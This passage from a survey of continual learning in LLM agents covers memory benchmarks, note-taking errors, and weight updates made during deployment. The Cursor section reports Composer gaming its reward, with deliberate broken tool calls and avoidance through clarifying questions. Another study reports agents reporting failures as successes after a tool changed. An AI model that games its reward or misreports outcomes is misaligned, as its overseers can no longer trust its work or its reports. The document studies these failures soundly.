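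Agents often gave too much weight to the latest instances. In the radio series, for example, a transmitter at 395 MHz might appear in two of the first six scans and be silent in the seventh. An agent that relies on the seventh scan would report that part of the band as free, when it should list the transmitter as present but inactive. Agents also made the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong early belief after feedback had contradicted it.

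The agents also failed to reuse what they had learned. To measure this, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first instance after each change in the environment, when the agent has no feedback on the new conditions and can rely only on earlier lessons. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these instances, though both improved once they had feedback again. GPT-5.4 still had the earlier instances in its context, so lost information is unlikely to be the main reason. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad benefited most from earlier lessons on these instances, but it adapted less well to new information afterwards.

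Experience sometimes made agents worse. Huang and Ma (2026) reran the six series with four models in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*. At poker, keeping the full history lowered GPT-5.4's average reward from 1.11 to 0.80 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 1.64 to 0.79. It raised the rewards of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, which had played worst without memory. The better players may have abandoned sound general play for theories based on a few hands, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

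### What Continual Learning Exam holds constant

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one example, a chip engineer's assistant lists bug fixes at the first level, needs that list to diagnose a faulty counter at the second, and adapts the fixes to an old chip design at the third. The tasks come in one fixed order, and the model's weights stay frozen. The agent keeps its memories and skills from one task to the next, but each task has new input files and application databases.

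Seventeen combinations of harness and model went through the whole series under two rules. One rule allowed an agent to submit its work once per level. Under the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. The median improvement across all 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

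That improvement combines the value of feedback with the value of a second try. It isn't a gain over a stateless baseline, because agents kept their memory under both rules. According to the paper, measuring what memory contributed would require resetting the harness before each task while holding the model, tasks, feedback and budgets fixed. Nobody has published results from such a run.

The falling pass rates at later levels are also easy to misread. With two submissions, Opus 5 passed the first level of 103 tasks but completed all five levels in only 28, which might suggest that it couldn't build on earlier work. Most of the fall comes from the rule that one failure ends the task:

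| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The pass rate doesn't steadily decline after the first level, so the drop from 103 to 28 isn't evidence that agents fail to learn. The tasks that reach level five may be easier than the rest, though, so the pass rate doesn't show learning either.

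The harness made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes and OpenClaw, and every one passed more levels in Hermes. With two submissions, the averages were 28.2% in Hermes and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than their memory, so this comparison doesn't show which part of the software helped.

### Making sure there is something to carry over

An agent can't gain from earlier tasks that have nothing to do with the current one, however good its memory. Many test series put tasks in a row without checking that they are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks can reuse solutions to earlier ones. A low gain on such a series is more informative, because the researchers know useful experience was available.

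Shu and colleagues also tested agents on tasks outside the series. They found limited improvement, and memory sometimes made agents worse. An agent may therefore remember a solution well enough to reuse it without having learned how to solve similar problems.

### How a better final score can hide forgetting

A memory system can raise an agent's total score while also causing it to forget how to solve some problems. Suppose an agent can solve 10 of 20 problems. One memory system helps it solve three more without losing any, for a total of 13. Another helps it solve eight more but causes it to fail four it could solve before, for a total of 14. The second system scores higher, but a user who needed those four problems solved would be worse off.

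In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed SeqMem-Eval, a set of measurements to separate these effects. They tested eight memory setups on coding, maths, science and household tasks, using the small model Qwen3-8B and the larger MiniMax-M2.7. Later in each series, they retested the agent on earlier problems, and they also tested it on similar problems they had held back.

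The household tasks, which take place in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, gave Qwen3-8B these scores:

| Memory system | During the series | On unseen tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 75.0% |
| AWM, which saves routines | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| ExpeL, which extracts lessons, one attempt per task | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| ExpeL, several attempts per task | 79.3% | 62.5% |
| G-Memory, which links experiences in a graph | 62.9% | 70.8% |

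ExpeL with several attempts had the highest score in the middle column, 26 points above the memory-free model, but it scored 12.5 points below that model on unseen tasks. Much of its high score probably came from the extra attempts, since the version with one attempt scored far lower. All the scores in the last column are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only a few dozen tasks, so small differences there mean little.

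Results on unseen problems were better in engineering, where all eight memory setups beat the memory-free model by 1 to 8.3 points. On APIBench, which tests calls to software interfaces, seven of the eight scored lower than the memory-free model, though several by less than a point. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was even weaker when the new problems came from a different kind of task.

Forgetting here means the agent's best result on a problem at any retest so far, minus its latest result. On average, it grew as the agent did more tasks. Part of that growth may come from the formula, which would rise with the number of retests even if the agent had forgotten nothing, as long as its answers varied from run to run. Suppose an agent's memory never changes and it has an 80% chance of solving a given problem on each test. With two tests, its best result averages 0.96, so it appears to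 have forgotten 0.16. With five tests, the figure is almost 0.20.

Another of Dong and colleagues' measurements avoids this problem. They gave an agent the same task again immediately after it had attempted the task, received feedback and updated its memory. Its success rate often rose by less than 5 percentage points, and sometimes fell. An agent that can't use a lesson on the task it came from is unlikely to apply it to other tasks. Memory also increased token use. Even simple retrieval of past examples used more than four times as many tokens as the memory-free model, and one method used 36 times as many.

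### Poor memory systems or a limit of fixed weights

Badly built memory systems may explain these results. If so, a better system should produce larger gains with the same model.

Huang and Ma tested this on CL-Bench. They split the memories from four existing systems into single claims and ran later tasks with and without each claim, five times each. They counted a claim as harmful if it reliably lowered the score. Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the series of tasks. If their statistical intervals are accurate, chance alone would make only about 2.5% of claims look harmful. Some of the harmful claims depended on information that wouldn't be available later, and others had gone out of date.

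Their own system, RIKA, is more careful about what it accepts. A claim that the environment has directly confirmed, such as the name of a database column, enters the memory immediately. A generalization has to wait until three pieces of evidence support it, and every contradiction subtracts one. RIKA drops claims that stay below the required level for too long. It produced larger average gains than the full history with all four models:

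| Model | Gain, full history | Gain, RIKA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | 20.1% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so these improvements came from the memory system. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Huang and Ma were testing their own design, and the difference with GPT-5.4 is smaller than the margin of error that Asawa and colleagues reported for that model. RIKA also did badly on some series. On the radio series, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.299 points from its full history but only 0.015 from RIKA.

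In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds and saved skills as it went. Its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only skills from the same family of tasks. The saved skills were identical in both cases, so the improvement came from using them on the right tasks.

The competing explanation is that a model with fixed weights can't draw general lessons from experience. A summary of *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* presents this argument through the neuroscience theory that the brain stores events quickly, then slowly consolidates them into general knowledge. Most agents have only the quick storage. The paper offers a proof that an agent relying on retrieval alone can't apply an abstract rule to a new combination of elements that doesn't resemble anything in its store.

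The clinical series fits this explanation best. With GPT-5.4, every memory system Huang and Ma tried scored between −0.034 and −0.004, compared with −0.007 for the same model without memory. The experts thought the series contained learnable patterns, but the agents seem to have followed misleading correlations. The weak results on unseen tasks in Dong and colleagues' tests also support this explanation.

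But the proof assumes an agent that relies on retrieval alone, and agents with fixed weights can do more than that. RIKA writes down general rules and gives the model the whole file, so no stored entry has to resemble the new task. *CLIN* (2023) reports that a text memory of what its agent had learned raised the agent's first-attempt score in a simulated science lab by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed unfamiliar games in so few actions that it almost certainly worked out rules on early levels and used them on later ones.

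So the claim is too strong as stated. Fixed-weight models can learn general rules, at least when the rules are simple and feedback is quick and clear. They may still be unable to learn a rule from confusing data like the clinical studies, but blaming fixed weights for that would require evidence that a model with changing weights does better, and CL-Bench hasn't yet tested such a model.

Better memory design may also have limits. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) show that old and new experiences compete for space when an agent retrieves memories into a limited context. The effect can resemble catastrophic forgetting, because old lessons that are still in storage don't help the agent if newer ones always take their place in the context.

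### What to expect from better models

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If poor design is the problem, improving the memory system should raise gains with any model. Better models should also help wherever the model writes and organises its own notes. If fixed weights are the problem, better models will score higher with and without memory, but their gain on unfamiliar tasks will stay close to zero until something updates the weights. The normalized gain on unseen tasks would be a better guide than the raw gain, which can't settle the question because it has to shrink as the stateless baseline approaches the maximum.

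With full history, Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash, although their developers sell Opus and Pro as the more capable models. The margins of error overlap for the Claude models but not for the Gemini models. These results don't support the idea that learning from experience improves automatically with general ability, but two pairs of models released within months of each other can't establish a trend.

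A newer test could help show whether agents improve because they remember facts or because they have learned better methods. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and measures how earlier experience affects the starting point, the search and the final result. Remembered facts should mostly improve the starting point, while learning how to do research should also improve the search that follows.

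## What should an agent write down, and what happens when a note is wrong?

An agent has to guess what will be useful later, and it may guess wrong or save something false. Huang and Ma tested saved claims one at a time and found that memory can make an agent perform worse.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines both questions using a video game, a database and large collections of documents. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report, describes the study's four layers of memory: the log of each session, the notes an agent chooses to write, organised knowledge such as a wiki, and the text the harness puts into the context window.

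### What makes a note worth writing

"Every note is a prediction that something will matter later," writes Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*. A simple formula shows what the bet depends on:

expected value = u × f × [(1 − q) × b − q × h] − c

Here u is the chance that a later session needs the information, and f is the chance that the agent then finds the note. The note is wrong with probability q. A correct note saves b, a wrong one wastes h, and c is the effort of writing and maintaining it. Ignoring c, the note is worth having only if q is below b / (b + h). If a correct note saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the note must be more than 90% likely to be correct.

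In Pokémon Red, players earn badges by defeating gym leaders. Anthropic gave two models playing the game a folder for notes, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost a million characters of notes in 413 files and had earned one badge. Claude Fable 5, released more than a year later, had about 43,000 characters in ten files and had earned four badges.

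Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for a battle, an item or a character. These notes soon went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 saved the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost. It didn't record its money or position, because it could read those from the screen at any time. A note about money would add almost nothing and would be wrong after the next purchase.

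The badge counts don't show how much the notes contributed. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that Anthropic describes one run per model, and Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general. A better test would give Fable 5 Sonnet 3.7's notes, or no notes. Few people run such tests because the game takes so long. The LessWrong discussion *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* also warns that changes to the harness make it hard to compare newer models with older ones.

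Anthropic's database experiment isolates memory much better, because it compares each model with its own stateless baseline. It uses the database series from CL-Bench, which rewards agents for answering questions with few exploratory queries. IT之家 gives these scores:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |
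| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |

If Anthropic kept the benchmark's limit of 15 queries and every answer was correct, Opus 5.5 went from about five queries per question to between two and three. The database suits memory unusually well because a note such as "electronics prices are in cents" helps with many later questions, and the agent can check it with one query. According to IT之家, after a failure the stronger models worked out a possible cause, tested it, and only then saved a rule.

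A good note still doesn't help if the agent never sees it. Lorica describes an agent framework tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur. The framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it picked six memory entries before seeing the task. The right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 occasions, so f was about 26%.

### A wiki built from 350,000 documents

Anthropic also tested whether repeated offline review could organise a company's records. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that the model worked through about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from the software company Stainless and built a wiki of linked pages. Anthropic scored answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria. Answers written with the wiki met 13% of the criteria after two review sessions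 and 48% after 128.

Much of that increase probably came from reading more of the documents. To read everything once, an agent would have to cover about 3.3 million tokens per session with 128 sessions, but 210 million with only two.

The finished wiki also did slightly worse than a search of the original documents, which met 53% or 54% of the criteria, depending on the account. The wiki and search together met 61%. The test had only 25 questions, so that improvement equals about two of them.

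The wiki helped more when an answer depended on several sources. Portfolio reports that on such questions about company mergers, the model scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search. A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), adds that the wiki had no clear benefit on a task where finding one document was mostly enough. Building and maintaining a wiki takes extra computing, so it makes most sense when many later questions will need the same connections.

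### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

A different part of Pokémon Red shows how much damage one false note can do. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from its western entrance to its eastern exit. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the cave and can't climb back up the ledge.

A Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, stands near the cave entrance, and Claude used it as a landmark. But Claude had wrongly written in its notes that the building was on the east side of the mountain. According to Qubit, whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

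The researchers then ran an offline review on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This comparison is more informative than the badge counts because both runs used the same model and began with the same folder. It's still a single case, and the review may have improved other notes.

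An error does much more harm once an agent saves it in its notes. Suppose an agent without notes has a 5% chance of confusing east and west in any session. It will make the mistake about once in 20 sessions. If an agent makes the mistake in its first session, saves it and trusts the note, it will repeat the mistake in the next 19. New evidence may not help, because the agent can use the false note to interpret what it sees. Claude's three falls were evidence that it was still west of the mountain, but they didn't lead it to correct the note.

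### When a true note goes out of date

Claude's note about the building was never true, but correct notes can become just as harmful when the world changes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each task. The simulation used 50 randomly generated series of 160 tasks, each divided into four phases of 40. The tools that worked stayed the same during the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed in the third and changed back in the fourth. The agent couldn't tell which phase it was in from anything it saw before acting.

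While the rules were stable, an append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, worked well. After the reversal, it did worse than no memory:

| Type of memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Replaces an entry after a new success | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after detecting failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

The memory in the second row did no better than the append-only memory because it could replace an entry only after a success. The agent kept choosing the old tool, so it didn't get the success that would have corrected its memory.

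TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also learns from failures. It labels each memory with a key for its subject, such as "tool for reading sales files", and counts the later results that support it (s) and contradict it (f). It then estimates how likely the memory is to be valid:

validity = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA stops using a memory if this figure falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A memory that had worked 40 times would need 95 failures to fall that far, so TEPA also withdraws a memory if it has at least three recent results and their success rate is below 0.34. It moves withdrawn memories to an archive, where a person can inspect them and TEPA can restore them if the old rule returns. A success rate of 0.950 means about two failures in the 40 tasks, mostly while TEPA was collecting evidence of the change.

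TEPA must have done slightly worse than append-only memory, on average, in the three phases other than the reversal, perhaps because it had to relearn the old rule when that rule came back. It led by 0.740 during the reversal but by only 0.167 over all four phases, and a tie in the other three would have left it with an overall lead of 0.185.

The simulated agent was a program with fixed rules and no language model, so these scores show what happens when an agent relies on its memory mechanically. Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA. But replacing the old fact with the latest one also gave 89.0%, so TEPA's extra steps did not improve accuracy when the text stated the new fact outright. On questions that required linking several facts, TEPA scored 4% and append-only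 memory 8%. TEPA also depends on correct keys. In the simulation, its success rate during the reversal fell to 0.777 when 20% of the keys were wrong.

Other tests with language models suggest that old notes mislead them too. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a search returned both an old value and a new one, agents sometimes averaged the two, asked which was right, or picked the old one. The notes had no dates or sources that could have shown which value to use.

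*Experience Rot* (2026) studied six models whose tools changed without warning. After using a tool successfully, agents stopped checking its results, and after the change they reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool.

### How rewriting distorts a note

An agent can also damage a note while trying to improve it. In an invented example from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user says "I like mild spicy food". One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one turns it into "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends wings made with ghost peppers, which are among the hottest chillies. As with repeated compaction, later rewrites can't recover the lost word "mild".

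Lam and colleagues propose keeping a permanent log of what happened and regularly correcting the notes against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the notes every N rewrites keeps the error below about Nε, plus whatever the correction misses. With 1,000 rewrites and a correction after every 20, the limit falls from 1,000ε to about 20ε. This result assumes that each correction works, and Lam and colleagues didn't test their design in experiments.

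Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect of rewriting. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule that changes one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. They then had it turn the correct solutions into written lessons, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results section gives it as the share it solved.)

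The solutions were correct, so bad data can't explain the decline. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one update, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 memory refreshes. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten rounds.

Zhang's companion page to *Useful memories become faulty* shows how a lesson deteriorates. A puzzle required recolouring the largest object. The first version of GPT-5-mini's lesson gave "max size" as an example of what to look for. After 50 rounds, the lesson described finding the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". This wording sounds more general, but it leaves out size, the attribute needed to solve the puzzle.

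Newer models had a milder form of the problem when they managed their own memory in a coding agent:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Zhang and colleagues say that every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that level. GPT-5.5 initially gained only 2 points, so any larger drop would leave it worse off than with no memory.

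### Keeping the record and changing the notes

These studies seem to support opposite advice. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping old entries in use does harm, while Zhang and colleagues found that agents did as well or better when they kept selected records of past attempts and wrote no lessons.

Overwriting notes loses useful information. *AMBER* (2026) compared two kinds of memory for agents that use websites. When the agent rewrote its memory at each step, a website's error message remained in memory after two steps in only 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. Agents with this memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to theirs. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier states, because it had erased the old values.

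A model may also change notes that have nothing to do with the new information. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which a model received each new statement and chose whether to keep, rewrite or delete the five most similar notes. For 13.3% of the facts tested, no version could be found afterwards, because the model had deleted them while handling statements about other subjects. GLM-4.6 caused a different problem by adding things it knew from training. For example, it recorded a team that a cyclist had joined after the period in question, which was true but not in the source material. Such additions led to wrong answers about that period.

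An agent can avoid most of these losses by keeping a permanent record that it never edits and a smaller set of notes that it can change. When a fact changes, it removes the old note from use but leaves the evidence in the record. Editing sparingly also helps. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two systems, one that rewrote a note whenever it received new information on the same subject and one that did so only when the new information contradicted the note. The second system made 301 changes, compared with 959 for the first, and answered every type of question better.

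Permanent records keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need general lessons as well as raw histories.

### When correction keeps up with error

Whether an agent can go on accumulating knowledge depends on how quickly its errors multiply and how quickly it removes them. Suppose it saves e new errors per session, and each existing error leads to r more, because the agent draws further conclusions from it. A review between sessions removes a share d of the errors. The number of errors E then changes as follows:

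Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + r)(1 − d)Eₙ + e

The number levels off only if (1 + r)(1 − d) is less than 1, which means that d has to be greater than r / (1 + r). Take an agent that starts with no errors, adds two per session, and derives one further error from every ten it already has. The review then has to remove more than 9.1% of the errors each time:

| Share of errors removed at each review | Errors after 50 sessions | Long-run result |
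|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 2,330 | Keeps growing |
| 5% | about 360 | Keeps growing |
| 10% | about 79 | Levels off at 200 |
| 20% | about 17 | Levels off at 17 |

The rates in the table are invented, and nobody has measured r or d for an agent in long use. But they show why a modest improvement in checking can matter so much over many sessions. A review that adds mistakes, as the editing in *StaleBench* did, also raises e.

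A review can remove an error only by checking the note against something more reliable. On Mt. Moon, the session log was enough because it recorded where Claude had walked, and buildings in the game don't move. A log is less useful when a tool has changed, since it may contain dozens of successes with the old method. The agent then has to look at what the tool does now. In *Experience Rot*, checking the stored result reliably exposed silent changes but required extra model calls. Version labels and pointers to the documentation did not do so reliably.

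General lessons need testing as well as a source. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solution at every step, but their loop saved each rewritten lesson without first trying it on the puzzle it came from. Before adopting a memory, one version of TEPA checks whether the memory helps on a suitable task, does harm on a task where it shouldn't apply, or affects an unrelated one.

Agents also have to decide which notes to check, since they can't check everything. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models with a limited number of checks often relied on an outdated constraint even though they could have looked up the record that withdrew it. Better rules for choosing what to check restored accurate decisions.

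For some notes, only a person can supply the correct information. Lam and colleagues suggest rejecting any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts, but they acknowledge that this could block a real change, such as a user's new address. If a protected fact is wrong, the rule would also block the correction. The agent can't establish where the user lives now from a log of past conversations, so it has to ask.

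## What do weight updates during deployment add, and what do they cost?

A note helps an agent only if the harness puts it in the context window. A weight update changes the model itself, so the lesson is available in every later session without being retrieved. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), the field used to assume that lasting ability is stored in the weights and comes from gradient training, but it now recognizes that ability can also build up in the harness.

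Weight updates differ most in how long they last. Some methods discard the update at the end of a document, some keep it in one copy of a model, and at least one company sends new updates to all its users several times a day.

### Updates that last for one input

In test-time training, the step that a model runs on its current input is

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W; x)

W stands for the weights that may change and x for the latest piece of input. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts x. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. Suppose W is a single weight that starts at 0, the loss is (W − 2)², which is lowest at W = 2, and η = 0.25. The first step moves W to 1 and the second to 1.5. Ordinary text needs no labels for this, because the next token serves as the right answer.

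In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues used this step to replace most of a model's attention to distant text. Their model attends only to the last few thousand tokens. As it reads, it trains part of its network to predict the text, so it retains older passages only as changes to that part's weights. Outer training produces starting weights that work well after such updates, much as *RL²* trained weights to make good use of a hidden state. With 3 billion parameters, the model gained about as much from longer texts as one with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, because storing a document in weights loses specifics, as summarizing it does.

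Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and puts a small memory network beside it. The memory network updates its own weights as it reads, most strongly when something surprising turns up, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Leaving out a momentum term, the rule is

M ← (1 − α)M − η∇ℓ(M; x)

A surprising input produces a large loss and a large gradient, so it changes the memory M more than a predictable one does. The factor (1 − α) gradually shrinks old contents, which makes room for new ones.

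Hope, a later Google prototype, extends Titans with several memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks follow the immediate context, slower ones hold more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. In Google's results, as reported in an IBM article, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several rival designs, and both Hope and Titans beat other compressed-memory models at finding details in long texts. These results come from tests of reading, and Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect interviewed in the article, said they don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

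Test-time training has also helped on hard puzzles. ARC Prize gives it part of the credit for the top entries in its 2024 and 2025 contests, and the 2025 winner reached about 24% on ARC-AGI-2 under tight limits on computing. General-purpose models have since scored much higher, with GPT-6.2 listed at 95.8% on ARC Prize's results page. The contest systems adapted their weights to the puzzles they were solving and then discarded the changes, so a system like that can learn very well within a task and still start every task with the same weights.

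### Fine-tuning on text the model writes itself

Making an update last requires choosing what to train the model on. Training directly on a new document teaches a model surprisingly little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues instead had a model write its own training material, using a two-loop system called SEAL.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A short fine-tuning run on that text produces an updated model, which answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the researchers try several self-edits per passage, keep the ones whose updated models answer best, and train the original model to write more like them.

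| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Zweiger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write study notes for itself that were about as useful as a much larger model's. But this training needed a set of questions to score each set of notes, and every trial required its own fine-tuning run of half a minute or more. When they fine-tuned the model on notes for one passage after another, it got worse on the earlier passages.

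Self-distillation needs no separate text. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with a worked example. Another copy, the student, sees only the question, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss compares two predictions by the same network:

loss = KL( p(answer | question, example) ‖ p(answer | question) )

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the loss reaches zero, the student answers as if the example were in its context, so the method turns in-context learning into a change of weights. It also inherits the limits of in-context learning, because the student has no improvement to copy when an example doesn't help the teacher.

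### Retraining on live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains models on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it is worth

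0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and trains on them. Releasing a version and gathering the data took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to a programmer but is a smaller improvement than learning to write better code.

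Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks, and users' reactions to it are less clear-cut. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes a cycle that turns user reactions into a new version in about five hours. In a live comparison, edits by the retrained model were 2.3% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later, because the reward depended on the edits it made, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the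 rewards. A benchmark would probably have missed the second, because a single clarifying question looks reasonable and the problem shows only in the overall rate of editing.

Both systems meet the definition of continual learning, because the updates last and happen during deployment. They are a long way from an employee who learns her own firm's systems, though. Cursor pools the reactions of all its users and ships one model to everybody, so a programmer whose project has odd conventions gets little from it and still needs a file of project rules. (If such a reward came from results many sessions later, it could also begin to shape what a model aims at.)

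### Why new training destroys old abilities

All of these methods risk catastrophic forgetting. Many tasks share the same weights, and the gradient for a new task carries no information about the old ones, so an update can overwrite what the network learned earlier. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

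IBM's article groups the remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training. Dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills. Regularization holds important weights near their old values, and its best-known form, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

ℓ(W) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(Wᵢ − Wᵢ*)²

Wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old tasks, Fᵢ estimates how much those tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the old task works best with a weight at 2 and the new one with it at 5. With a new loss of (W − 5)² and a penalty of 2(W − 2)², training settles at 3, so the model keeps only part of the old ability and learns only part of the new one. When both tasks depend on a weight but need different values, protecting the old task limits how well the model learns the new one.

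Developers also use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Removing the added weights restores the original model exactly. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a book on another subject.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put eight update methods through the same sequences of tasks, all starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. In one sequence, the model trained on tool use, then finance, then biology. In another it had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, while a second set of facts, which hadn't changed, served as a check for damage. Four of the methods show the range of results:

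| Method | What it changes | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, automatic prompt rewriting | The prompt | Quickest to pick up finance and the changed facts | Lost nearly all its gain in finance after biology; score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| Self-distillation | All weights | Finished all three subjects at or above its starting scores | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
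| GRPO, reinforcement learning | All weights | Learned changed facts with little damage to the others | Got worse at predicting share prices, where the reward was mostly noise |
| In-place test-time training | Some weights, reset after each input | Lost little | Kept nothing from one stage to the next |

Self-distillation was the only one of the eight methods to end all three subjects no worse than it began. In this test the teacher was the model's own previous version, which pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour. That helps when the model has to add new skills to old ones, but does harm when it has to replace something it learned earlier. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation should cause the same problem.

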